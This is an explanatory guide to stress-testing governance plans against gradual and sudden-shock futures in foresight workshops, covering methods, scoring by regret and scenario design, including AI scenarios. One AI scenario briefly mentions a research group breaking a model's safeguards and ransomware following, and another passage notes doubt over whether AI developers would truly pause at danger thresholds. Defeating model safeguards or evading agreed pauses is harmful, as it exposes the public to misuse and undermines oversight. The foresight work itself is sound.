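# Stress-testing governance plans against sudden change in foresight workshops

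## What does it mean to stress-test a governance plan against sudden change?

A governance plan sets out the rules a government, company or international body intends to use to control an activity, who will enforce them and what the enforcers will do if something goes wrong. A stress test checks how such a plan would perform in each of several possible futures. *The Futures Toolkit* (2024), a manual from the UK Government Office for Science, describes it as a way to see how well policy options "stand up to a range of possible external conditions". Governments also call the practice wind-tunnelling.

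People who write governance plans usually assume that conditions will change slowly enough for consultation, legislation and enforcement to keep up. In a structured foresight workshop, those who would carry out the plan test this assumption by working through one future with gradual change and another with an abrupt event, and recording which of their commitments still hold. Many recent workshops of this kind concern artificial intelligence, but the method is decades older and grew out of military planning and the oil industry.

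### Foresight and forecasting

A forecast gives the probability that a defined event will happen by a defined date. "There is a 20% chance that US unemployment will exceed 8% before the end of 2028" is a forecast, and anyone can score it once the date has passed. Foresight is structured work on several possible futures, done to prepare decisions. Its basic unit is the scenario, a coherent account of one possible future. Nobody can score a scenario this way, because its author doesn't claim that it will happen.

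The case for scenarios rests on how poorly forecasts handle major change. Most forecasting models, according to GO-Science, project historical trends forward. An analyst can vary the inputs, for instance with high, medium and low economic growth, but the model's picture of how the whole system operates stays fixed, and the model becomes less reliable as the world departs from that picture. Pierre Wack, one of the founders of scenario planning at the oil company Shell, did not think that better techniques or more forecasters would solve this, since no single right projection follows from past behaviour. *Three Decades of Scenario Planning in Shell* (2005) repeats his complaint that forecasts do reasonably well while tomorrow resembles today, but fail when planners most need them, at the major shifts that make whole strategies obsolete.

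Stress-testing and forecasting overlap in practice. *Steering AI's Future* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025), a report for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), quotes a definition of foresight in which the aim is not to "get the future right". Yet the report also counts expert surveys that produce dated forecasts as a foresight method. The overlap makes sense because a planner who learns that a commitment fails in one scenario still has to decide how much to spend on fixing it. That depends partly on how likely the scenario is, which can't be determined from the scenario alone.

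### Goals and commitments

"Protect workers from sudden job loss" is a goal, and it gives a workshop little to test because it stays attractive in every scenario. A commitment is a named actor's statement that it will do something, or refrain from it, often under a specified condition. In an invented example, a labour ministry commits to doubling the length of unemployment benefit within 30 days if the unemployment rate rises by one percentage point in three months. A workshop could find that the ministry lacks the legal power to act alone, that its payment system needs half a year to absorb the change, or that official statistics would show the rise too late.

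A trigger is the observable condition meant to activate a commitment. In July 2026 Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies, universities and civil-society groups, brought 46 people to Washington to discuss AI and jobs. Some proposed triggers, much like the invented one, that would expand unemployment insurance automatically. Others replied, according to the coalition's *Planning for More Than One Future* (2026), that governments have historically built such anticipatory policy only after a crisis forced them to. The participants agreed that the public should share in the wealth that AI generates but could not agree on a mechanism, so they had a shared goal but not yet a commitment.

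Some AI companies have also made conditional commitments, in their responsible scaling policies, to pause development if a model crosses a danger threshold before adequate protections exist. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, noted large uncertainty about whether a company past the threshold would stop or find a way to carry on when it compiled material for a set of AI scenarios in 2024 and 2025.

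### Gradual and sudden-shock scenarios

In a gradual scenario, which many sources call linear, present trends continue at a steady pace. In a sudden-shock scenario, an abrupt event or jump changes conditions faster than institutions normally act.

Suppose a government plans a rule requiring large employers to reserve some jobs for trainees, and the rule takes two years to adopt. If the affected occupations lose 3% of their jobs a year, about 94% of those jobs still exist when the rule takes effect, and employers are still recruiting. If hiring instead collapses within a single quarter, the same rule takes effect about seven quarters later, after two years of school-leavers have already looked for a first job without its help.

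Whether a change is sudden depends on how quickly the institution responding to it can act. Three months is a long time for a central bank that can change its lending terms overnight, but a very short time for a parliament. The relevant measure is warning time, the time between the first usable sign of an event and the point when a response is too late. If an institution needs longer than that to act, its commitment fails, however sensible it is.

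Partnership on AI's *Steering AI's Economic Impacts, Before They Arrive* (2026) describes the two scenarios for 2030 that the Washington workshop used. In the "Fast" scenario, AI and robotics advance more quickly than they do now, and job losses come far faster than tax and welfare systems "built for gradual change" can adapt. In the "Slow" scenario, AI keeps improving, but at a slowing pace, and workers face underemployment, contract work and unstable incomes.

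Gradual change can also defeat a plan. In Partnership on AI's version of the slow future, the harm spreads without the headline unemployment figures that normally prompt a government to respond, so the invented benefit trigger described above would never fire. A commitment can fail this way even if it would take effect quickly enough in a sudden shock. A plan that has passed only one of the two checks may therefore still have the other fault.

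The organisers wanted the comparison to produce a list of actions worth taking whichever future arrives. The technical term for this quality is robustness, which means performing acceptably in all the scenarios considered rather than performing best in one. Looking for robustness can change a proposal. Partnership on AI reports that American participants who favoured public services independent of employment proposed expanding Medicare and Social Security, the existing US programmes for health insurance and pensions, in case the fast future left no time to set up new ones.

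### What "discontinuous" can mean

Many writers call a sudden shock a discontinuity, and they use the word loosely. *Writing on the Wall* (van Notten, 2005), a doctoral thesis on scenarios, gives the emergence of the internet, the SARS outbreak, terrorist attacks and the collapse of communism as examples. These pose different problems for anyone who has to write a plan.

A technology jumps when a capability arrives much earlier, or in a much larger step, than expected from the trend. The Centre for Future Generations describes an extreme case, "discontinuous take-off", in which a leading developer goes from automating half of its AI research to artificial superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) in less than a month. Rules that define what they cover by the features of older systems may not fit the new one at all.

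A triggering event is an accident, an attack, a market crash or something similar. It changes what people know and how soon they have to act, even if the technology stays the same.

In a political break, power changes hands, or the people who hold it change what they will support. An election or the collapse of an alliance can cause this. The commitment may then lapse because the office that made it has a new occupant or no longer exists, even though the technology has developed as expected and no accident has occurred.

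The Centre for Future Generations kept these apart in its list of drivers, with separate entries for the take-off, a global economic crisis, a Chinese move against Taiwan that cuts off the supply of AI chips, and the 2024 American presidential election. It also noted that one can lead to another, and that losing Taiwanese chips, for example, could set off the economic crisis and make an AI arms race between the United States and China more likely. If a facilitator announces only that "something discontinuous happens", one participant will plan for a new kind of machine while another plans for a change of government.

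The duration of a change also matters. *Global Discontinuity* (2023), a paper on long-range environmental and social scenarios, uses "discontinuity" only for lasting shifts in how a system works and excludes disturbances after which the system returns to its earlier path. That definition suits a study of the coming century but is too narrow for testing commitments, because a six-week disruption is enough to break a promise with a 30-day deadline.

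### From RAND to AI

The American futurist Herman Kahn often gets the credit for scenario planning. According to the management magazine strategy+business, he began telling brief stories about how hostile nations might use nuclear weapons in the late 1940s, when he was a young analyst at RAND, a research organisation that worked for the US military. Gaston Berger and Bertrand de Jouvenel developed a similar practice in France. Harvard Business Review (2013) reports that the Americans came to attach probabilities to their futures, while the French concentrated on what ought to happen. Ted Newland and Pierre Wack, who brought the method to Shell, knew both traditions but followed neither, requiring only that a scenario be plausible.

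Shell made the method famous. By 1973 its planners had raised the possibility of an oil crisis with management, and in October of that year the Yom Kippur War led to an Arab oil embargo. Shell (2024) claims that its decision makers "were mentally prepared for the worst because they had already imagined it". Madureira, who studied what Western analysts could have known before the crisis, provides independent support for part of this claim. He names Wack and Newland among three men who had guessed what was coming and says their predictions "almost succeeded", though Wack had rejected prediction as a standard. This does not establish how much the scenarios changed what Shell did.

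Many other organisations copied the approach. According to Harvard Business Review, one US government report estimated that 85% of the scenario studies surveyed followed or derived from Shell's process. Governments also adopted it. In a 2008 survey of Dutch government departments and related research institutes, nearly all respondents knew of scenarios and more than 90% used them. *Using scenarios for environmental, nature and spatial planning policy* (2019), from PBL, the Dutch environmental assessment agency, cites these figures under a heading warning that users do not always apply scenarios as intended.

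Scenario planning became well known because of a shock, but much public work then used it to describe smooth change. Van Notten found that scenario studies do not routinely consider discontinuity. For example, *Global Discontinuity* notes that the emissions scenarios the UN's climate panel used in the early 2000s explicitly left out "surprise" and "disaster" cases. The paper attributes such omissions to several habits, including a belief in gradual change, scientific caution and a preference for models built on continuous equations, and to the need for consensus among risk-averse governments. The need for consensus is the most relevant explanation for a governance plan, because officials who must approve the scenarios may remove those in which their own arrangements collapse. The paper's evidence comes mainly from global environmental studies, and it notes that business and military planners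 perhaps pay more attention to surprise.

Foresight work on AI is recent. The OECD has run an expert group on AI futures since July 2023, and Perset and colleagues report that the group identified 38 potential future risks and 66 possible policy responses. The Centre for Future Generations finished its scenarios in April 2025, and the Washington workshop followed fifteen months later.

### Workshop, tabletop exercise and game

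Organisers use these names loosely, but the formats differ in what participants do. The definitions in *Exercise Descriptions*, from the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), are a convenient starting point.

In a discussion workshop, participants speak for themselves and build something together, such as a new procedure or a mutual-aid agreement. At the Washington meeting, for example, small groups revised a list of draft recommendations in response to the two scenarios and voted on the results.

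In a tabletop exercise, participants say how they would respond to an unfolding crisis, often in assigned roles. FEMA distinguishes a basic form, in which the emergency stays constant, from an advanced one, in which new messages change the situation during the discussion. Exercise designers call these messages injects, which may be written notes, simulated phone calls or videos. Participants consult their actual plans and legal powers as they answer, and the facilitator works their decisions into what happens next.

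A game adds rules and usually opponents. Two or more teams make moves, and the designers either script the consequences in advance or decide them during play. *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Avin, 2024) distinguishes scenario planning, in which participants explore a range of futures as one team, from wargames and other role-plays, which set participants against each other. When Avin wrote the survey, he knew of no such exercise on the long-term future of AI. His conclusions led directly to *Intelligence Rising*, a role-play game on the subject.

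The format affects what a test can uncover. A company that promises in a workshop to delay a product is describing its intentions. In a game, a rival team can release a competing product in the next round, and the players who made the promise must decide whether to keep it. A stress-testing workshop often borrows from the other formats, for example by introducing an inject (a new development in the scenario) halfway through the day. In all of these formats participants only talk, whereas in the drills and full-scale exercises that emergency services also run, people carry out the procedure or move the equipment.

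### Who has to be in the room

GO-Science recommends that the people responsible for developing and implementing a policy test the policy options, along with some outside experts. It also wants senior decision-makers to take part, because it believes the benefits of futures work come from their involvement rather than from a report they receive at the end.

When a test examines a set of commitments, there is a further reason to involve the people responsible for keeping them. They know constraints that no published document contains, such as how many inspectors are on leave in August, which minister has to sign, and how long the last emergency purchase took. An outsider who reads that an agency will act "within 30 days" can only take the figure on trust. The people responsible are also the ones who can say whether they would keep the commitments, and who can rewrite any they would not.

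The same position gives them a motive to report that everything would work. Including outsiders partly remedies this, as does confidentiality. The Washington workshop ran under the Chatham House Rule, which allows participants to use what they hear but not to reveal who said it. About a third of the participants came from industry, including leading AI developers. Most of the others came from trade unions and civil society, and there were several guests from international institutions.

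Partnership on AI lists no national or state officials among the participants. Yet legislatures and public agencies would have to enact and run two of the ideas that drew support in the American discussions, wider unemployment insurance and new taxes on capital gains. The participants were well placed to judge whether such measures would help if change came quickly, but only the people who run a state's benefit office could have told them whether it could pay the money out in time.

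## How does a stress-testing workshop run?

*Policy Stress-testing* (2024), a facilitator's worksheet from GO-Science, describes a basic stress test that takes two hours and 25 minutes, plus half an hour beforehand to prepare the room. These timings are suggestions that facilitators can adapt.

| Start | Length | Activity |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | 5 min | Introduce the aims and the agenda |
| 0:05 | 20 min | Present the scenarios |
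| 0:25 | 10 min | Present the policy options |
| 0:35 | 60 min | Test the options in each scenario |
| 1:35 | 10 min | Break |
| 1:45 | 30 min | Compare the results and discuss what they imply |
| 2:15 | 10 min | Choose what to take forward and identify further work |

Much of the work happens outside the session. Someone has to write the question, divide the plan into parts and find a set of scenarios before the participants arrive, and someone has to rewrite the plan after they leave.

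### Fixing the question and dividing the plan

The organisers begin with a scoping question, which GO-Science advises them to display prominently. A good question specifies a subject, a date and a test, such as "Which of our commitments on AI in hospitals could we still keep in 2030?", so participants can tell when they have gone off topic. A broad question like "Is our AI policy ready for the future?" gives them little guidance.

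The plan also needs to be worked out in some detail. New Zealand's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (DPMC) recommends the method for options that officials have already developed enough to test.

*Anticipating Futures*, the International Civil Society Centre's June 2026 guide for charities and campaign groups, gives detailed instructions for dividing a plan into components. Eilidh Kennedy and Michel Maietta, who wrote the guide, recommend between five and 15. They argue that a group loses nuance with fewer and that the exercise becomes unmanageable with more. One of their examples, Islamic Relief's strategy for 2023 to 2033, has nine components.

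Kennedy and Maietta want the components to express what an organisation is trying to achieve, not its detailed activities. That suits a charity reviewing its general direction, but a governance plan needs to be divided more finely, into single commitments. "The regulator will inspect every high-risk system once a year and suspend any that fails" contains two commitments. If the number of systems suddenly multiplied, the regulator might still have the power to suspend them but too few inspectors to find out which ones fail.

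The organisers then have to keep the wording fixed until the test is over. Otherwise participants can rescue a commitment by reading something into it that it doesn't contain. *Stress-testing university AI governance* (2026) presents a method for testing universities' written rules from documents alone, in which the researcher freezes the text before starting. The test covers all the rules that apply, not just the university's AI policy. A workshop could also include all the applicable rules, since a promise to suspend a system within a week may depend on a contract or an appeals procedure in another document.

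### Participants and scenarios

Kennedy and Maietta suggest groups of three to seven people from different parts of the organisation. GO-Science gives the presenter 20 minutes to explain what scenarios are for and introduce each one, with a one-page handout per scenario. Kennedy and Maietta add an optional session of about an hour beforehand, in which each group writes something set in its scenario, such as a news headline or diary entry.

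Participants may then resist the scenario by arguing that it will never happen or by softening it until their policy works. GO-Science tells facilitators to hold each group to the logic of its scenario. Kennedy and Maietta tell them to avoid debate about which future is most likely.

Many organisers borrow their scenarios, because building a good set is slow. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre spent over two and a half years building the set it uses, with more than 100 experts, according to the EU Policy Lab's *Reference Foresight Scenarios* (2023). The Environment Agency, England's environmental regulator, took the four scenarios for the test in its *Future of environmental monitoring* (2024) from an earlier GO-Science report on wireless technology.

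A borrowed set of scenarios may contain no shock. The four wireless scenarios differ in how far the technology has developed and how widely people have taken up digital living, but none is built around an abrupt event. Kennedy and Maietta strongly recommend including at least one disruptive future, because participants tend to fill their scenarios with incremental change. They name the COVID-19 pandemic and the abrupt dismantling of USAID, the US government's aid agency, as examples of the greatest recent threats to charities' strategies.

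### Testing laws against shocks

The European Parliament's research service commissioned Andersen, Lunkeit and colleagues to study how to test legislation against events like these. In *Stress-testing EU policies* (2021), they reviewed practice in Finland, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom and found no ready-made model that the Parliament could adopt. They also found no example of a government testing a law against an event from outside the law's policy field, although the pandemic had just shown how far the effects of a health crisis can spread. They therefore devised a method and piloted it in three policy areas.

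They listed about ten high-impact, low-probability events for each area, many of them from an older EU-funded collection of "wild cards". The events ranged from a global economic depression to invisibility spray and first contact with extraterrestrial intelligence. The four team members then rated the events from one to ten, separately and without discussing them first. They considered how likely each event was, how severely it would affect different parts of society and how much it would require EU action. They then chose two events per area from those with the highest scores.

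| Policy area | Legislation | Events |
|---|---|---|
| Robotics and AI | The proposed AI Act | Large-scale cyber-attacks on critical infrastructure; floods that redraw the map of Europe |
| Informing and consulting workers | Three directives, on mass redundancies, transfers of businesses and consultation | Crop failure across the Mediterranean from drought and wildfires; a global economic crisis |
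| State aid to companies | Treaty rules and the temporary frameworks that accompany them | A new pro-war US president; a surge in the illegal economy |

For each event, the team drew a "futures wheel", a diagram of three successive rounds of consequences, starting with the direct ones. They checked the wheels with two outside experts and the Parliament's research service, then used the wheels to test the legislation. They also searched the legal texts for features that allow a quick response, such as emergency exceptions, review dates and discretion for national authorities.

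Andersen and colleagues concluded that a few carefully selected events are enough for a worthwhile test, and that each additional scenario takes resources and makes the results harder to communicate. They were judging their own method, though, and the same four people had chosen all six events. Their decision to allow events with no obvious connection to the law is worth copying, and presumably led them to test the AI Act against a flood.

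Fernandes and Heflich (2023), in *Stress-testing to promote the resilience of EU policies*, reported a later test of EU rail policy against four shocks:

- a persistent heatwave
- a ban on combustion engines in new heavy lorries from 2035
- a destructive cyber-attack on the European rail traffic management system
- a Chinese invasion of Taiwan

The regulation on rail freight was not ready to keep freight moving if demand rose rapidly and unexpectedly, which is the kind of weakness a shock test should reveal. A careful reader could have found other weaknesses without a shock test, such as the combined transport directive's failure to account for congestion around big cities. Fernandes and Heflich don't think the Parliament should test every policy. They also want it to consider probable shocks, whereas the earlier study concentrated on improbable ones.

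### Judging each commitment

In the GO-Science procedure, groups spend an hour deciding whether each policy is robust, redundant or in need of modification in each scenario. The Environment Agency followed this pattern in a two-hour workshop. It had written several "statements of intent" about the future of environmental monitoring, for example that networked sensors would provide data in real time, and wanted to know which to put first. Twenty-one participants from the agency and other government bodies split into four groups, and each group judged two statements in two scenarios. The groups first listed what would help a statement succeed, what would hinder it and which events might force a change, then marked it green, red or yellow.

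The agency then sorted the statements by how robust they were in each scenario and prioritised them for implementation or modification. Its case study includes a sample results table but not the actual verdicts, so readers can't tell how many statements failed.

These three verdicts are not precise enough for testing commitments. "Redundant" suits a sensor programme that newer technology has made unnecessary, but not a rescue fund that people badly need and that can't pay out. Kennedy and Maietta distinguish relevance (whether a component still matters in the scenario) from effectiveness (whether it can achieve its intended results). However, they give the same middle mark to a component that is relevant but ineffective and to one that is effective but irrelevant. A group testing commitments should record relevance and effectiveness separately, because it is looking for commitments that people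 need but that don't work.

The Joint Research Centre's *Stress-testing of policy options using foresight scenarios* (2024) describes a pilot on standard essential patents, which protect technology that a product must use to comply with a standard such as 5G. The pilot compared five policy options and a baseline in four scenarios for 2040. It took place early in the European Commission's impact assessment but was not an official part of it.

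ip fray's *EU Commission paper contemplates lower standard-essential patent royalties for cleantech* (2024), a hostile commentary on a patent news site, lists the options. After the baseline come increased transparency, a "FRAND solution" (FRAND stands for fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory licensing), an industry-led clearing house, a clearing house under an independent authority with uniform prices, and patents free of royalties.

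The Joint Research Centre's report on the scenarios also gives results from June 2022 for six options in an unnamed EU initiative. All but one cell matches what ip fray reported about the patents pilot, so the results very probably come from the same test.

| Option | Storms | Endgame | Struggling Synergies | Opposing Views | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Slightly positive | Slightly negative | Slightly negative | Neutral | Not robust enough |
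| 2 | Slightly positive | Positive | Positive | Positive | Robust |
| 3 | Slightly positive | Neutral | Positive | Positive | Relatively robust |
| 4 | Positive | Neutral | Slightly positive | Slightly positive | Relatively robust |
| 5 | Positive | Very negative | Negative | Negative | Negative |
| 6 | Negative | Very negative | Slightly negative | Negative | Negative |

Option 5 did as well as any other option in "Storms", a world in which societies have turned inwards, but badly in the other three worlds. A planner who had considered only "Storms" would have had no reason to reject Option 5.

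The Commission later withdrew its proposal on these patents. ECIPE (2025), a Brussels think tank on trade policy, argued that a separate European framework risked fragmenting international licensing and starting a regulatory race between countries. This kind of stress test is poorly suited to catching such problems because participants ask how the policy would perform in a given scenario and can easily overlook how the world would react to the policy.

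The Joint Research Centre treats an option as robust if it performs well in most scenarios. Kennedy and Maietta use a similar rule, in which a group keeps components with mostly good marks, drops those with mostly bad ones and adapts the rest. Both rules are risky when only one scenario contains a shock, because a commitment that works in three gradual futures but fails in the sudden one still gets mostly good marks. Kennedy and Maietta partly correct for this in their next session, where groups preparing for several futures use the worst case as a final check.

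At the suggested two to three minutes each, 15 components would take 30 to 45 minutes per scenario, but the schedule allows at most 25. Seven or eight components would be more realistic.

### Scores and regret

Verdicts in words may not settle a choice between options that each do well somewhere. A group can then use numerical scores, as in this invented example. A government wants to regulate AI systems that help run the electricity grid, and a workshop scores three options from 0 (useless) to 10 (fully effective):

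- **Incremental rules:** the regulator updates technical standards every two years.
- **Emergency powers:** a minister can order any system offline.
- **Rules with a pre-agreed trigger:** ordinary standards apply until AI causes two regional blackouts within a month, after which stricter limits take effect automatically.

An option's regret is how far its score falls below the best score in the same scenario. In the gradual scenario, the best score is 8 and emergency powers score 4, so their regret is 4.

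| Option | Score, gradual | Score, sudden | Regret, gradual | Regret, sudden | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incremental rules | 8 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Emergency powers | 4 | 7 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Rules with a pre-agreed trigger | 6 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The maximum regret is the most the government could lose by choosing that option instead of the best one. By this measure, the rules with a trigger are the most robust option, even though they don't come first in either scenario.

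A single fact can reverse the ranking. Suppose a grid engineer points out that investigators need six weeks to establish whether AI caused a blackout. The trigger would then fire too late, so the group lowers that option's score in the sudden scenario from 6 to 2. Its maximum regret rises to 5, and emergency powers, whose maximum regret is still 4, become the most robust choice.

The ranking also depends on which options are on the list. For example, participants could return to the original scores and add a permanent ban on AI in the grid, which scores 0 in the gradual scenario and 10 in the sudden one. The ban has a maximum regret of 8, so nobody using this measure would choose it. But it raises the best score in the sudden scenario to 10, which increases the regret of the rules with a trigger to 4 and ties them with emergency powers.

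The regret calculation does not include probability either. With the original scores, incremental rules have the highest expected score if the chance of the sudden scenario is below about 29%, and emergency powers have the highest if it is above about 67%. Regret is therefore most useful when nobody can defend a probability, since otherwise it leaves out useful information.

The same calculation works on the Joint Research Centre's table if the words are converted to numbers, from −3 for "very negative" to 2 for "positive". Option 2 then has a maximum regret of 1, options 3 and 4 have 2, and option 5 has 5, which fits the Centre's own verdicts. The conversion assumes equal steps between the words, but the participants may not have treated the steps as equal.

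### Recording reasons and revising the plan

The engineer in the example could correct the score only if the group had written down the mistaken assumption behind it, as in "6, because the regulator can confirm the cause within days". The Environment Agency put a scribe in each group to record such assumptions. DPMC has participants ask what might "break" the policy, which outside events should prompt a change and how officials would notice them.

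The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) has a version that ends in a list of risks instead of verdicts. Participants sort the risks by impact and by how much the team can influence them. This would suit a programme that is already running, when it's too late to choose a different one.

*Stress-testing university AI governance* uses the strictest form of record. The researcher makes the AI system in the scenario more capable step by step and applies fixed decision rules to check whether the university's rules meet several conditions at once. The researcher then records the breakpoint, which is the first step at which the university's rules fail, and describes the failure so that another researcher can trace it back to the documents. This record is easier to audit than a group's judgement, but it leaves out anything the staff know that nobody has written down.

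GO-Science reserves only the last ten minutes for deciding what to take forward, so the rewriting has to happen later. Kennedy and Maietta set aside a second workshop of up to two and a half hours for it. Afterwards the organisers log each component's old and new wording, the reason for the change and any open questions. A small team checks progress against the revised strategy, normally once a year.

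Kennedy and Maietta also tell facilitators not to reopen a decision to drop a component. This keeps the second workshop moving, and they suggest inviting comments from colleagues and partners between the two workshops. But the decision may rest on about ten minutes of discussion across four scenarios, which seems too little to justify dropping a public commitment that other people rely on.

In the invented example, the government could revise the trigger to fire after two regional blackouts within a month, whatever their cause. The regulator would know within hours that the condition had been met. But the stricter limits would sometimes apply after an ordinary storm, so the group has to score the new version in both scenarios. If it scores 5 in the gradual scenario and 6 in the sudden one, its maximum regret is 3, and it is again the most robust option.

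### Choices that affect the result

Organisers have to decide whether people score alone before they talk. Andersen's team scored alone first, while Kennedy and Maietta have each group discuss a component and then agree on a mark. If five people privately give a commitment 9, 8, 3, 3 and 2, the split is more informative than the average of 5, which none of them believes. The two high scorers may know about a reserve fund the others have never heard of, or they may have written the commitment themselves. A facilitator who has the private scores can ask why they differ, but if the group talks first and reports an agreed 5, the question may never come up.

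GO-Science would ideally assign one group to each scenario, which gives people time to absorb it. But an apparent difference between two scenarios may then only reflect a difference between the two groups. The Environment Agency's design probably had the same weakness. If it tested four statements, its four groups covered the 16 combinations exactly once, and each verdict came from about five people with no second group to check it. Kennedy and Maietta avoid this by having every group score every scenario, though this leaves less time for each.

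Organisers can also mix people from different sides in each group or give each side its own group. Andersen and colleagues found that mixed groups are best at working out the consequences of an event, since one person's expertise supplies the next step in another's reasoning. Separate groups are better at exposing a conflict. If regulators score a reporting rule 8 and the companies that must obey it score it 3, the disagreement is visible, whereas a mixed group might have negotiated a single score that hid it. To get both benefits, organisers can have each side score separately and then mix the groups for the discussion.

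Voting rules can hide disagreement. Kennedy and Maietta ask groups to seek consensus and otherwise decide by majority, and they prefer groups with an odd number of members to avoid ties. If an even-numbered group can't agree, it enters the middle mark. But that mark also means "partially effective", so a later reader can't distinguish a group that thought a component half worked from one that split evenly. Recording the vote count would solve this.

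In the second workshop, each participant in the groups preparing for several futures gets five stickers to distribute as votes among proposed additions to the strategy. This kind of vote favours ideas useful in many futures over one that is vital in a single disaster. Kennedy and Maietta therefore have the group adopt all the proposals for the worst case before voting starts.

Confidentiality involves a similar trade-off. Under the Chatham House Rule, an official can more easily admit that her agency would miss a deadline, but outsiders can't find out whose judgement a score reflects. Any unnamed panel has this problem. ip fray complained that the patents pilot relied on five or six anonymous experts and suspected that they might all have been Commission officials. The site had no evidence of who they were, but its readers couldn't rule this out without names. Organisers can publish a list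 of the institutions present and label each score by type of participant, such as "regulator" or "company". These labels reveal little about any individual in a group of 21, but a group of six may include only one regulator, whom the label would identify.

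## How are gradual and sudden-shock scenarios built?

If no existing set of scenarios suits the plan, the organisers have to build one. A test of suddenness needs two scenarios that reach the same outcome at different speeds, but the standard construction methods are much better at producing scenarios with different outcomes.

### Choosing the drivers

A driver is a factor that distinguishes one future from another, such as how fast AI improves or whether two governments cooperate. Planners usually start with a long list and cut it. The Centre for Future Generations began with 25 candidates, each of which could change a major decision about investment, treaties or safety research. It gave each one a checkable definition. For example, "automated AI R&D" means that AI agents can speed up the whole AI research process at least threefold, and a "clear front-runner" is a developer at least a year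 ahead of its competitors.

The team then kept the nine drivers that were most independent of each other, to avoid counting one development twice. It dropped job loss because that depends largely on how autonomous AI systems become. It also dropped candidates that were causes of the nine drivers, including most of the abrupt events, such as the discontinuous take-off. The writers later brought some of these back, for instance by putting an invasion of Taiwan into one of the endings. The list of rejected drivers is therefore worth keeping, because an organiser who needs a sudden-shock scenario can look for shocks there.

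Choosing a scenario's drivers involves judgement. *Scenarios in Computing Research* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2025) reviews 59 computing papers that used scenarios and quotes an earlier scholar's warning that scenarios are "always selective and political". In a stress test, the people who choose the drivers also decide which weaknesses the participants can find.

### The two-by-two matrix

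The simplest way to turn drivers into stories is to pick the two most uncertain drivers, give each two opposite values and combine them. This produces four themes, and planners write a story for each theme that seems useful.

Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi (2026), in *Polyscene*, illustrate this with a simplified version of Shell's position in 1972, using events of their own. The two drivers are whether the oil producers' cartel stays united and whether the Middle East stays at peace. War with a united cartel leads to an embargo, while peace with a divided cartel leads to economic growth. People at the time roughly expected peace with a united cartel, so Shell's managers would have learned little from that scenario.

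Speed can be one of the two drivers. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* introduces its scenarios with two axes. One runs from fast progress, in which AI-automated research leads to autonomous general-purpose agents, to gradual progress that levels off in narrower applications. The other distinguishes centralised development under one dominant actor from decentralised development by several competitors. Two axes give only four corners, so at least two of the five scenarios must share a corner. The axes are a summary for readers, and the Centre built the scenarios with a more elaborate method.

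### Morphological analysis

In morphological analysis, planners list the possible states of each driver, form all the combinations and discard the inconsistent ones. The Centre treated each of its nine drivers as a yes-or-no question, which gives 2⁹, or 512, combinations.

Because 512 futures are too many to discuss one at a time, the team looked for pairs and triplets of values that don't fit together. Each one rules out every combination that contains it. For example, the team judged that the United States and China would not enter an all-out, state-led AI race unless AI could automate AI research, which removes 128 combinations and leaves 384. That judgement is debatable, because governments have raced to build nuclear weapons and reach the Moon without any self-improving technology. Participants are unlikely to notice a mistaken exclusion, because they never see the scenarios it removed.

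The Centre for Future Generations removed other combinations because they seemed less relevant to policy. For example, it left out futures in which powerful AI models are free to download and nobody misuses them on a large scale, although it did not consider such futures unlikely. Leaving them out makes sense for a set of warnings, but in a stress test it would stop participants from discovering that a rule on open models is needlessly strict in such a future.

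The team then grouped the surviving combinations into about ten types, wrote them up year by year and sent the drafts to 20 outside experts, none of them directly affiliated with industry. The first draft of the arms-race scenario ended in acute conflict between the United States and China. After comments from the experts, the team added an ending in which the rivalry lasts for years without direct war. The team considered giving each scenario a probability but decided against it.

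The finished set has five scenarios, called Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off, and each has two endings. Plateau is the clearest case of gradual progress. A shortage of training data and falling investment slow AI down until 2027, when a fictional company, FrontierAI, gambles on a training run with five times the computing power of any public model so far. From there the story splits:

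- **A bright winter:** The new system is only slightly better. AI shares collapse, but useful products survive and most people have time to adapt.
- **Decentralised mayhem:** The gamble succeeds, and a rival soon releases a comparable model for anyone to download. In December 2027 a research group breaks the model's safeguards, and ransomware attacks overwhelm retailers, logistics networks and local governments.

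The set's most gradual scenario contains a sudden shock in one of its endings. A slowdown in AI research as a whole makes little difference to a town council whose computers stop working.

The two endings share a history but differ in almost everything that follows, so comparing them is not a controlled test. A government might promise to restore public services within a week of any cyber-attack and be able to keep that promise only in the bright winter. It might fail in the other ending because of the speed of the attacks, their number, or because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

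The method itself also doesn't produce a better comparison, because a yes-or-no driver records whether something happens but not how quickly. Automated AI research counts as a "yes" whether it arrives over three years or in three weeks, so a gradual and a sudden route to the same future are the same combination among the 512.

### Adding an event to a baseline

Planners can also start with a single scenario, usually a continuation of present trends, and insert an improbable but damaging event. They give the event a date, trace its consequences and leave the rest of the scenario unchanged. Andersen's team tested European laws in a similar way.

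Climate researchers have begun adding extreme events to their scenarios because these typically describe average conditions. In *From Narratives to Quantification*, Menke, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) worked with people from the energy, health and finance sectors, partly in a two-day workshop with 30 participants, on three extreme storylines for Europe about heat stress, too little and too much water, and a politically fragmented world. The project examines these extremes both in a future with 1.5°C of warming and in one that follows current policies. Using two baselines helps separate the effect of the event from that of the background conditions. For example, if a hospital's plan works during a heatwave in the cooler future but fails in the warmer one, the heatwave alone does not explain the failure.

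Adding a disaster to a baseline scenario makes change more sudden, but it also adds damage that the baseline lacks. A commitment that fails in the disaster scenario might have failed just as badly if the same damage had built up over several years.

### A matched pair

To isolate the effect of speed, the gradual and sudden-shock scenarios should have the same cause and the same end state, and differ only in the time between them. The Slow and Fast futures used at the Washington workshop don't meet this standard, since they differ in how capable AI becomes as well as in speed.

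In an invented example, 90,000 call-centre workers in one country lose their jobs to AI, over three years in the gradual scenario and over three weeks in the sudden one. The government has promised to start every redundant worker on a training course within 60 days, and the colleges can admit 3,000 people a month. In the gradual scenario 2,500 workers a month need a place, so the government keeps its promise. In the sudden scenario the last worker waits about 30 months, and since the total number of workers is the same, the failure must come from the speed of the job losses.

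The government has also set aside €600 million for the courses, which cost €10,000 per worker. That covers 60,000 workers, so the money runs out in both scenarios. If participants had tested only the sudden scenario, they might have blamed the shock and recommended an emergency reserve, even though the fund is too small in either case.

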